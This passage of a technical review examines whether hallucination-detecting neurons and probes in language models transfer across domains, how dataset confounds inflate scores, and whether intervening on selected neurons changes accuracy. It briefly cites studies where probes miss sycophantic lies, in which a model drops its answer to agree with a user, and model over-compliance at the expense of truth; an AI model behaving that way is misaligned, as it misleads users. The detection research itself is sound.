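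Direct transfer matters most to someone who has no labels for the new data, but a failed transfer doesn't prove that the neurons are uninformative. Suppose a neuron's value is higher on false answers in one dataset (AUROC 0.8) and lower on them in another (AUROC 0.2). A classifier trained on this neuron in the first dataset scores 0.2 on the second, while a retrained one reverses the neuron's weight and scores 0.8. Retraining is therefore an easier test, and it needs a comparison with random neurons, which can also do well with a new classifier. Derogar Odolou and colleagues made that comparison, and their selected neurons had a clear advantage on TriviaQA but not on TruthfulQA. Selecting neurons again on the new data reveals little about accuracy, since Cavus and colleagues found that classifiers could transfer between datasets that shared no selected neurons.

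### Six domains and five models

The widest test of direct transfer for hallucination neurons is in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, from April 2026. It used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets:

| Domain | Dataset | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question in its own words |
| Legal | CaseHOLD | Pick the right legal holding from five |
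| Financial | FinancialPhraseBank | Assign a sentence to one of three sentiment classes |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | Pick the right answer from four |
| Moral | ETHICS | Make a two-way moral judgement |
| Code | Devign | Decide whether code has a vulnerability |

The researchers tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model and domain, they trained an L1 classifier on contribution scores, then applied it to held-out examples from all six domains. These are the AUROCs averaged over the five models, with the training domain in the rows and the test domain in the columns:

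| | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
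| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The classifiers average 0.783 when tested on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 when tested on other domains. Every model has this gap, from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. Code lowers both averages because the classifiers barely detect wrong answers about code, even after training on it. Without code, the averages are 0.823 and 0.590, so the gap remains.

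Law and science are a partial exception. In Mistral-7B, the classifier trained on science scored 0.845 on law, almost as high as the classifier trained on law, which scored 0.862. But 42 of the 150 transfers between domains scored below 0.5, and the lowest score was 0.210, for a Nemotron classifier trained on code and tested on moral questions.

The researchers conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons. They attribute the link between law and science to shared logical reasoning, and they interpret the scores below chance as active interference, in which neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. In practice, a classifier trained on one of these tasks usually needs new labels before it is useful on another. But the direct-transfer test does not establish that the neurons differ, because the researchers neither retrained classifiers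 on the old neurons nor compared the neurons selected in different domains.

### Why a classifier might fail in a new domain

Some of the variation is sampling error. The test sets had between 26 and 264 examples. On the smallest, Llama's set of moral questions, the classifier trained on general knowledge scored 0.876 and the one trained on moral questions scored 0.805. The robustness analysis gives a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.94 for the latter's performance, so the difference is weak evidence that the classifier trained on general knowledge is better.

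Small samples can't explain the lowest scores, however. Nemotron had 66 moral test examples. If half of its answers were false, an uninformative classifier would have a standard error of about 0.07, so Nemotron's score of 0.210 is about four standard errors below chance. Phi's classifier trained on law scored 0.256 on 192 moral questions, almost six standard errors below chance.

The label also means different things in different domains. In TriviaQA, a false answer is a factual error. In FinancialPhraseBank, it is a disagreement with human annotators about the tone of a sentence, and in Devign it can be a missed bug. Few people would call all of these hallucinations, and there is no strong reason to expect one set of neurons to predict them all.

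The tasks also differ in answer format. Law and science are the only two standard multiple-choice tasks and the pair with the best transfer. Their shared format explains this at least as well as shared reasoning does. Moral judgement and code both have two answer options and transfer poorly, but the code classifiers had little signal to transfer.

Format matters because some neurons may register which answer the model gives. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" to 30 of 100 questions. The model says "yes" to 28 of these and, wrongly, to 30 others. It then gives 32 false answers, of which 30 are "yes", and 68 true answers, of which 28 are "yes". A neuron that registers only whether the model says "yes" detects false answers with

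AUROC = (1 + 30/32 − 28/68) / 2 = 0.76

This neuron scores 0.24 on a dataset where the model overuses "no" to the same extent. It carries no information about truth beyond the model's preference for one answer, yet it appears to detect hallucinations well on one dataset and in reverse on the other.

The results for individual models fit this explanation. Classifiers trained on law scored 0.256 on moral questions with Phi, 0.374 with Mistral, 0.604 with Llama, 0.747 with Qwen and 0.779 with Nemotron. If the two domains used unrelated neurons, all five scores should be near 0.5. Large deviations in both directions suggest that the classifiers use something present in both domains whose relation to errors depends on the model. A preference for one answer would produce this pattern, though other properties could too. Comparing only true and false answers that chose the same option would test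 this, but the paper doesn't do so.

These differences may also explain why transfer worked better in earlier studies. Gao and colleagues' TriviaQA classifiers still worked on biomedical questions. The questions in their datasets and in those of Cavus and colleagues all require short factual answers in free text, so a false answer means much the same thing in each dataset.

### Shared and task-specific signals

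Studies of the residual stream have found similar limits to transfer. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to detect wrong answers on seven tasks from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test factual recall, worked on one another's questions. Those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well.

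With an L1 penalty, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates, while the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30%. Low overlap alone could come from an arbitrary choice among correlated coordinates, but Azizian and colleagues also ran a stronger test. They combined the probes for six tasks in a weighted sum, using labels from the seventh task to find the weights that best detected errors on it. This combination did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh task, so the other six probes had missed part of what was useful there. A single probe trained on the other six tasks together also fell short.

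Classifiers did not transfer well to biology in Azizian and colleagues' study, although Gao and colleagues' classifiers did. Azizian and colleagues used the residual stream at one layer at the end of the answer, while Gao and colleagues used neurons from all layers, averaged over the tokens with the factual claim. Azizian and colleagues' TriviaQA questions also came with a passage to read, so errors there may have been failures of comprehension rather than recall.

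Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) later found much broader transfer in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements, which were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and did well on the other four. But the probes largely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its answer to agree with the user.

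They also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that dataset, a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is below chance, because Ying and colleagues deliberately reversed the usual relation between truth and the label. This reversal explains the score without a special set of neurons for lying.

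A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where transfer between two domains fails. The results of Azizian and colleagues suggest a less interesting explanation, because adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all tasks. If the probes barely interfere with one another, their sum can work on every task without containing anything that the tasks share. Success on domains included in training is therefore weak evidence of success on a domain left out.

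Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare two classifiers than counting shared components. For weight vectors w_A and w_B, they compute

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two classifiers' scores on those data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights. The close fit is partly built in, because classifier B is nearly perfect on its own domain and any classifier whose scores follow B's must do well there. The measure is still useful for selected neurons. Two classifiers without a single neuron in common can have perfectly correlated scores, which the Jaccard overlap would miss.

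Evidence from outside hallucination research is less direct. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) used a gradient-based score to find task-specific neurons in Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned only those neurons. They trained on tasks that included Amazon food reviews and tested on others that included film reviews. As they trained a larger share of the neurons, performance on the new classification tasks increased, and so did the overlap between tasks. They suggest that the overlap helps explain the transfer. However, training a larger share would have increased the overlap anyway, along with the amount of training, because two random sets that each contain 10% of a model's neurons overlap by 10% on average, and two that each contain 70% overlap by 70%. A better test would fix the share and compare different pairs of tasks.

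### When the classifier can recognise the dataset

Pooling several datasets looks like a safeguard against neurons that suit only one of them, but it can create a new confound if the datasets have different error rates. A classifier can then score well by recognising where a question came from. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four medical datasets: MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA, which contain exam questions, and two parts of PubMedQA, one labelled by experts and one generated automatically. These are the counts for Meditron-7B:

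| Dataset | False answers | True answers | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 7,548 | 2,629 | 74% |
| MedMCQA | 3,549 | 1,446 | 71% |
| PubMedQA, expert-labelled | 325 | 605 | 35% |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 225 | 4,585 | 5% |

How well would a score do if it knew only the dataset? Vankadaru and colleagues don't report this, and the calculation here is not theirs, but their counts are enough to work it out. Give every answer its dataset's share of false answers as a score. A false answer from MedQA then outranks all 6,636 true answers from the other three datasets and ties with the 2,629 true answers from its own. Counting ties as half, it wins 7,950.5 comparisons. The corresponding figures for the other datasets, in the order of the table, are 5,913, 4,887.5 and 2,292.5. With 11,647 false and 9,265 true answers in total,

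AUROC = (7,548 × 7,950.5 + 3,549 × 5,913 + 325 × 4,887.5 + 225 × 2,292.5) / (11,647 × 9,265) = 0.770

The Meditron probe reached 0.796. The next table gives the same calculation for all four models, then the AUROC of the probe on pooled data and of separate detectors trained and tested within each dataset.

| Model | Dataset only | Pooled probe | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA, expert | PubMedQA, automatic |
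|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.719 | 0.808 | 0.661 | 0.722 | 0.868 | 0.954 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.770 | 0.796 | 0.582 | 0.612 | 0.852 | 0.939 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.586 | 0.600 | 0.719 | 0.778 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.667 | 0.863 | 0.785 | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.974 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing which dataset an example comes from is almost as useful as the probe. On the exam questions, which make up nearly three quarters of the data, their detectors are only a little better than guessing. The paper's separate comparison of token positions gives slightly lower scores for these questions, 0.55 to 0.58 at the first generated token.

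The numbers are consistent with the pooled probe recognising the dataset, but they don't prove that it does. Only 24% of Meditron's pairs of one false and one true answer come from the same dataset. The detectors within each dataset have an average AUROC of about 0.60, weighted by the number of pairs. A classifier that matched this average within datasets and ranked answers from different datasets by their dataset's error rate would score about 0.795 on the pooled data, almost the same as the probe's 0.796.

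Llama is different. Its probe is far above the dataset-only score, and its detectors do well within every dataset. BioMistral lies between these extremes.

The same confound can put spurious neurons at the top of a ranking. For Meditron, about half of the true answers come from the automatic PubMedQA dataset, but only 2% of the false ones do. A neuron that had one value on all the questions in that dataset and another on everything else would have an AUROC of 0.74 and a Cohen's d of 1.37, higher than the 1.28 of the best real neuron. But it could not separate true answers from false ones within any one dataset.

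For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the AUROC of the layer's first principal component is within 0.005 of the dataset-only score. The signal that random sets of neurons pick up easily in these models may therefore be mainly the difference between PubMedQA and exam questions. We do not know whether random neurons would catch up with selected ones as quickly within a single medical dataset.

Vankadaru and colleagues' direct-transfer results show the same division. In the three medical models, detectors trained on either part of PubMedQA scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on the exam questions. Meditron's detectors scored 0.732 and 0.819 between the two parts of PubMedQA but only 0.511 and 0.530 between the two exam datasets, although there was little signal to transfer there. In Llama, by contrast, a detector trained on MedQA scored 0.821 on MedMCQA, and one trained on MedMCQA scored 0.762 on MedQA.

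### Shortcuts within one dataset

The same problem can occur on a smaller scale within a single dataset, because some topics are harder for a model than others. To measure this, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier on sBERT encodings of questions to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer them correctly. sBERT is a small text encoder with no access to LLaMA. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for a probe on LLaMA's own hidden state.

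When the training and test questions in ParaRel came from different domains, the text-only score fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. Both had relied heavily on which domains are difficult for the model.

Seo and colleagues subtract the text-only score from the probe's score to estimate how much the probe learns about the model itself. This estimate rises from 0.06 before the split to 0.13 after it. But AUROCs aren't additive. If the two sources of information are independent and Gaussian, their squared separations add instead. Under this assumption, the model-specific signal alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78 before the split and 0.69 after it, so it would be stronger than the subtraction suggests in both cases and would weaken after the split. A high text-only score is a useful warning that the probe may be relying on the text, but the difference between the two scores is hard to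 interpret.

Some datasets also reveal the label in the wording of the answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put the answer text in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple measure of word similarity between false and reference answers reached 0.98 without using the model. On the other two datasets, where the model wrote freely, the same measure did no better than chance. Two probes on upper layers still reached about 0.91 on one of them, HaluBench, but all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the other, RAGTruth.

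The RAGTruth result is less decisive than it looks because the test set had about 100 examples. The standard error was around 0.06, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.6 could easily have scored in that range. The high scores on HaluBench should also be interpreted cautiously, because the dataset mixes several domains and the word measure can't show whether a probe recognises the domain.

A neuron can fail on new data even when the confound is uncorrelated with the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved this for a small two-layer network in *Feature Contamination*. Each input combined core features, which determined the class, with background features that were independent of it. If a neuron is active mainly on one class, examples of that class drive most of its weight updates during training. These updates add the class's core features to the weights, along with any background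 features in the examples. Examples of the other class have the same background and could cancel this effect, but the neuron is mostly inactive on them. The neuron therefore responds to both kinds of feature. When the background changes, the neuron's value changes too, and the network makes errors.

If language models learn in a similar way, a neuron could be relevant to the task and still work poorly on other data. Balancing the labelled data would not help, because the dependence on background arose during training.

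Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful neurons of this sort in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to the model's preferred answer, then removed a share of them from one layer. About ten examples from the new task were enough to choose the layer and the share. LLaMA2-7B-Chat improved from 44.90% to 49.68% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 88.63% to 93.54% on film-review sentiment. Removing random neurons generally didn't help.

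Ali and colleagues interpret the removed neurons as shortcuts learned from particular datasets. The gains show that removing the neurons helped, but not what the neurons did. The method kept whichever removal worked best on the new task, so it could also have corrected a preference for one answer option. A more direct test would be to plant a known shortcut in the training data and check whether the method finds the neurons responsible for it.

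### Safeguards

The simplest protection against the dataset confound is to have the same proportion of false answers in every source, which makes the dataset-only score exactly 0.5. For Meditron, balancing true and false answers within each dataset would leave 9,250 of the 20,912 examples, which loses more than half the data but keeps enough to be workable. The same approach works for answer options. If "yes" answers are false as often as "no" answers, a neuron that responds only to the answer can't predict errors.

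Researchers who want to keep all the data can compare only answers from the same dataset. If dataset g has p_g false and q_g true answers, and neuron j has an AUROC of A_jg on it, the combined score is

A_j = Σ_g p_g q_g A_jg / Σ_g p_g q_g

The imaginary PubMedQA neuron scores 0.5 by this measure because its value never varies within a dataset. Any folding must come after the averaging, because otherwise a neuron that scores 0.8 on one dataset and 0.2 on another would look excellent on both. In Meditron's case, MedQA would have about 76% of the total weight, so equal weights, or each neuron's worst score on any dataset, would be better for finding neurons that work on all the datasets.

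Requiring a neuron to indicate the same class in several independent datasets also removes most neurons that pass by chance. At the 1% level, about 3,500 of 348,160 useless neurons would pass in one dataset, but on average far fewer than one would pass in all of four datasets. A neuron that tracks a confound common to all four would still pass, for example if false answers tended to go with longer questions. Matched examples deal better with a known confound. In their sycophancy data, for instance, Ying and colleagues paired cases that had the same question and user biography and differed only in the user's preferred answer and the model's final choice.

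A text-only baseline is useful for detecting confounds that nobody has thought of. If a classifier that sees only the question does nearly as well as the selected neurons, the neurons may reflect the topic. The best test of generalisation is to select the neurons and train the classifier on all domains but one, then test on the one left out. The layer, k and penalty must also be chosen without using that domain.

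A classifier that works on several held-out domains may still fail on the next, so it is worth labelling a small sample from the domain where it will be used. With 50 true and 50 false answers, an uninformative classifier's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to detect a reversed classifier with an AUROC of 0.2. The same sample can be used to set a new cut-off.

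## What happens when the chosen neurons are changed

A neuron's value can predict a label even if the model doesn't use that neuron, so researchers test for use by changing neurons' values while the model runs. Antverg and Belinkov did this with the three rankings of M-BERT dimensions that they had also compared by probing. The probes showed which dimensions hold information about an attribute such as tense, and the interventions tested which ones M-BERT uses to predict words.

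They changed the top k dimensions of a word's vector in layer 2, 7 or 12, let the remaining layers run and looked at the word M-BERT predicted. One method set the dimensions to zero. The other, which they call translation, moved each dimension towards its average for a different value of the attribute:

h_j ← h_j + α_j (q_j(z′) − q_j(z))

Here q_j(z) is the average of dimension j over words with the current value, such as present tense, and q_j(z′) is its average over words with the new value, such as past tense. The coefficient α_j falls from 8 for the highest-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest. Ideally only the attribute changes, so that "makes" becomes "made" rather than "prepared".

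Zeroing hardly ever had this effect. In most cases Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero without changing the output. When they zeroed 600 to 700, M-BERT mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. Translation worked far better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 dimensions in the difference-of-means ranking gave the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases and some other error in 12%. Zeroing the same dimensions gave 0% and 1%.

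The Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets in the probing experiments, but it usually had the weakest effect here. For English tense in layer 2, it changed the tense in 26% of cases using 150 dimensions, while the difference of means reached 38% with 30. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it. However, their comparison favours the difference of means, because translation moves each dimension in proportion to the gap between its class averages, and this ranking puts the dimensions with the largest gaps first.

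### Class-selective units in image networks

Image classifiers give a more surprising example. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its units are channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image. They scored every unit with a selectivity index:

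SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. They then set units to zero, starting with the most selective, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from zeroing units in random order. In trained networks, removing class-selective units did less damage than removing random ones. Only in the last of the network's four modules, just before the final decision, did removing selective units do more damage.

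The index may explain part of this result, because it gives high scores to units that prefer a single class. A unit that responds to only one class out of 1,000 scores 1, but it does not respond to nearly any other image, so it carries only about 0.01 bits of information about the class. A unit that responds equally to 500 classes and not at all to the others carries a full bit, yet scores only 0.33. Random units may therefore be more informative than selective ones.

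Selective units also had a role early in training, which tests on a finished network do not detect. Ranadive and colleagues found that suppressing selectivity from the start of training lowered final accuracy, while suppressing it from the fifth pass through the data made little difference.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. In one network, accuracy improved by over 2%. In another, cutting selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by only about 2%. They preferred this method to removing single units, which can mislead. If several units do the same job, removing any one of them changes little, even when the job is essential. They also described conflicting results from language models. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing selective units did more harm than removing others, but tests on the sentiment unit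 from 2017 were inconclusive.

### Changing a feed-forward neuron

In a transformer's feed-forward block, replacing the value z_j with z′_j adds (z′_j − z_j)w_j to the block's output. Researchers have three common choices for the new value:

- **Zero** removes the neuron's whole contribution.
- **A multiple** αz_j suppresses the neuron when α is below 1 and amplifies it when α is above 1.
- **The neuron's mean** m_j keeps its average contribution but removes the differences between examples.

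The choice between setting a neuron to its mean and setting it to zero matters when its value is always far from zero. Suppose a neuron's value is 4.8 on true answers and 5.2 on false ones, and its output vector has length 1. Setting it to its mean of 5 removes all its information about the label and moves the block's output by only 0.2. Setting it to zero moves the output by about 5. If the answers then get worse, the cause may be that later layers depend on the constant part of the neuron's value, which is unrelated to the label.

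Changing random neurons in the same way shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because a change in an early layer passes through more of the model. Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) saw this in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, using GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. Amplifying arithmetic neurons in layer 8 lowered performance on poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, while amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 left arithmetic unchanged. Ideally the random neurons should also contribute about as much to the output as the selected ones, since zeroing a neuron whose activation is already near zero changes little. As another useful comparison, Wang and colleagues perturbed neurons in the order of their scores for other tasks.

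Researchers also need to check whether the model still works. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) compared neurons linked to fabricated citations with five random sets and checked whether the model still wrote its answers in the required format. The format was valid in 100% of cases when the selected neurons were set to zero, 99% when they were amplified and 97% when random neurons were set to zero. Broken formatting therefore can't explain the results, but a model can lose factual knowledge and still format its answers correctly.

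### Four tests of hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied the values of their hallucination neurons by factors between 0 and 3 and measured over-compliance, their term for satisfying a user's request at the expense of truth or safety. Amplifying the neurons generally increased over-compliance and suppressing them reduced it, although the response was uneven in some models. They report no random-neuron control for this experiment, so part of the shift could be an effect of changing any neurons. They concluded that simple scaling is not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

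*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* used similar factors but counted wrong answers. The researchers tested three models on 200 held-out questions from each of six domains. Zeroing the neurons selected for a domain raised the error rate in that domain by 0.0019, or about seven answers in 3,600 (p = 0.316). Tripling their values lowered it by 0.0006. The p-value for zeroing implies a standard error of roughly 0.002, so the experiment could have detected an average change of one percentage point. Changing random neurons had no effect either, but these were drawn from the whole model rather than from the same layers as the selected neurons.

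In each medical question-answering model, Vankadaru and colleagues steered the layer where detection had worked best. They changed the neurons with the highest contribution scores, which are not necessarily the neurons that best separate true from false answers. The output changed by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more or less likely, and neither of the two broader directions they tried gave reliable control.

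They tested each of 16 combinations of model and dataset with McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that are correct in one condition and wrong in the other. If b answers are correct only in the first condition and c only in the second, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). With 16 tests, some would probably look significant by chance, so they applied Holm's correction, under which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/16, or about 0.003, the next below 0.05/15, and so on. None of the 16 comparisons was significant after the correction.

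Of these groups, only Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect on factual accuracy. Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.496 to 0.472 (p < 0.001). Zeroing seven in MedGemma 4B lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 0.486 to 0.477 (p = 0.026). The table lists these results with the others. If an outcome is a rate, the table gives the change as a fraction of all answers.

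| Study | Intervention | Outcome | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Scaling by 0 to 3 | Over-compliance | Generally rises with the factor | Not reported |
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | Zeroing | Error rate | +0.002 | About 0 |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Steering | Size of change in output | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Cavus and colleagues, TriviaQA | Zeroing | Accuracy | −0.024 | −0.014 |
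| Cavus and colleagues, BioASQ | Zeroing | Accuracy | −0.009 | +0.018 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that zeroing the selected neurons has a larger effect than zeroing random neurons from the same layers, but their p-values compare the zeroed model with the unchanged one. On TriviaQA, accuracy was only one percentage point lower with the selected neurons zeroed than with random ones zeroed. On BioASQ, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as zeroing the selected ones, and in the opposite direction. The paper reports only one random-control result for each model, with no measure of spread, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

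The p-values may also be too small. A loss of 0.9 points is four or five answers in 500, too few to give p = 0.026 in an exact test, so the analysis probably pooled the five runs. If those runs reused the same questions, the pooled answers are not independent.

### What could reconcile the results

The most important difference between the studies is probably the outcome they measure. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 falsely. Suppressing its hallucination neurons makes it less likely to comply, so it declines ten questions it would have got wrong and two it would have got right. False answers fall from 50 to 40, but accuracy also falls, from 50% to 48%. Gao and colleagues would measure less over-compliance, while Cavus and colleagues, who mark refusals as incorrect, would measure lower accuracy.

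The effect could disappear in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* because in five of its six domains the model is asked to choose from fixed options, so it has little opportunity to refuse. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would test this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that changing the neurons damages the model generally. If the neurons pushed the model towards false answers, zeroing them should raise accuracy and doubling them should lower it. In Cavus and colleagues' experiment, both changes lowered accuracy in both models. Doubling the neurons lowered it by 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.9 on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues did not test the altered models on other abilities, and they acknowledge that a general loss of capability could explain their results. It could also explain the results of Gao and colleagues' amplification experiments, since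 a damaged model might become worse at recognising a false premise.

Redundancy could hide a real effect. If 100 neurons contributed equally to a tendency, zeroing nine of them would remove 9% of it. When the model always picks its most probable answer, as in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, such a small shift changes the answer only when the top two are almost equally probable. But redundancy cannot account for the whole disagreement, because Gao and colleagues saw an effect with similarly small sets of neurons.

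Some of the null results also come from small samples. For McNemar's test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level, the number of questions needs to be roughly

n ≈ 7.8 d / δ²

where d is the share of answers whose correctness changes in either direction. With d = 0.05, detecting a one-point difference takes about 3,900 questions, and more after a correction for 16 tests. The largest medical test set had about 2,000. For Llama on the automatic part of PubMedQA, the test set contained only about 18 false answers. Vankadaru and colleagues acknowledge that several such comparisons had too little power. Their overall estimate is more informative than the individual tests, and it leaves room for an advantage of up to about one point over random neurons.

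### Larger effects on ordinary classification

Li and colleagues obtained much larger effects with neurons selected by integrated gradients. They changed 100 neurons in total, zeroing supportive neurons and doubling inhibitory ones to lower performance, and doing the reverse to raise it. Relative to its original value, LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy on sentiment questions fell by 66.9% with the first change and rose by 24.3% with the second. LLaMA 2-13B's accuracy fell by 36.6% and rose by only 2.9%.

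Li and colleagues compared these changes with two controls. Changing 100 random neurons in LLaMA 2-7B did not lower accuracy and raised it by at most 2.4%. Changing the 100 neurons with the highest values did not work for either raising or lowering accuracy, which suggests that the selected neurons have more in common than high values. The published description does not mention matching the random neurons by layer. Li and colleagues also reported the best of several mixtures of supportive and inhibitory neurons, which makes the method look more effective, but only by a few points, too little to explain a fall of two thirds.

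Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a rise of 24.3% means that LLaMA 2-7B started at no more than about 80%. After the fall, its accuracy was 27% or lower, which is close to guessing among four options. The damage may therefore not have been specific to the task, and the altered model may have lost the ability to choose an option at all. Li and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they set aside the neurons that several tasks shared, the rest mainly affected the task for which they had been selected.

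This success depends partly on the criterion, because integrated gradients give higher scores to neurons that affect the answer. The criteria used to choose the hallucination neurons measured only how the neurons related to the label.

Akhtar and colleagues did choose neurons from labels. They found ten neurons in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium that were more active on positive film reviews and ten that were more active on negative ones, then amplified them on 200 reviews from SST-2. They grouped the reviews by how strongly the model preferred one label:

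margin = |P(positive) − P(negative)| / (P(positive) + P(negative))

On the 66 reviews with a margin below 0.30, accuracy rose from 34.8% to as much as 93.9%. On the 45 with a margin above 0.60, accuracy did not change in any of 60 settings. Amplifying neurons in the other layers tested had no consistent benefit.

These gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because the neurons had to be amplified by a factor of around twelve and there was no random-neuron control. Any disturbance that moves the model towards one label will flip the close cases first and leave the confident ones unchanged. Akhtar and colleagues also do not explain how they chose whether to amplify the positive or the negative neurons for a given review. If they used the correct label, the experiment shows that these neurons can push the model towards a chosen answer, but not that amplifying them makes the model better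 at classifying reviews.

### Effects on the model and value to a classifier

A neuron's value depends on its input weights, while its effect on the model depends on its output vector and on how later layers process it. In the medical models, for instance, steering gave no reliable control in the layers where detection worked best. A downstream classifier needs only the value, so a failed intervention is no reason to drop a neuron that predicts well on held-out data.

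A neuron can also be essential to the model but useless to a classifier. If a neuron's value is 5 on every example, setting it to zero could ruin the model's answers, but a classifier can't use that value to tell the examples apart.

A successful intervention also does not show that a neuron will predict well on other data. If the neuron in the earlier example, which registers whether the model says "yes", also pushes the model towards "yes", suppressing it will change many answers. But the neuron will still be misleading as an error detector on datasets where the model says "no" too often.

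Suppressing a behaviour or explaining how the model produces an answer requires interventions. Testing whether a classifier can do as well without a neuron only requires deleting that neuron's column from the activation record, refitting the classifier and comparing the scores on held-out data. If the neuron has close substitutes, their columns have to be deleted too, because otherwise the refitted classifier will give them more weight.
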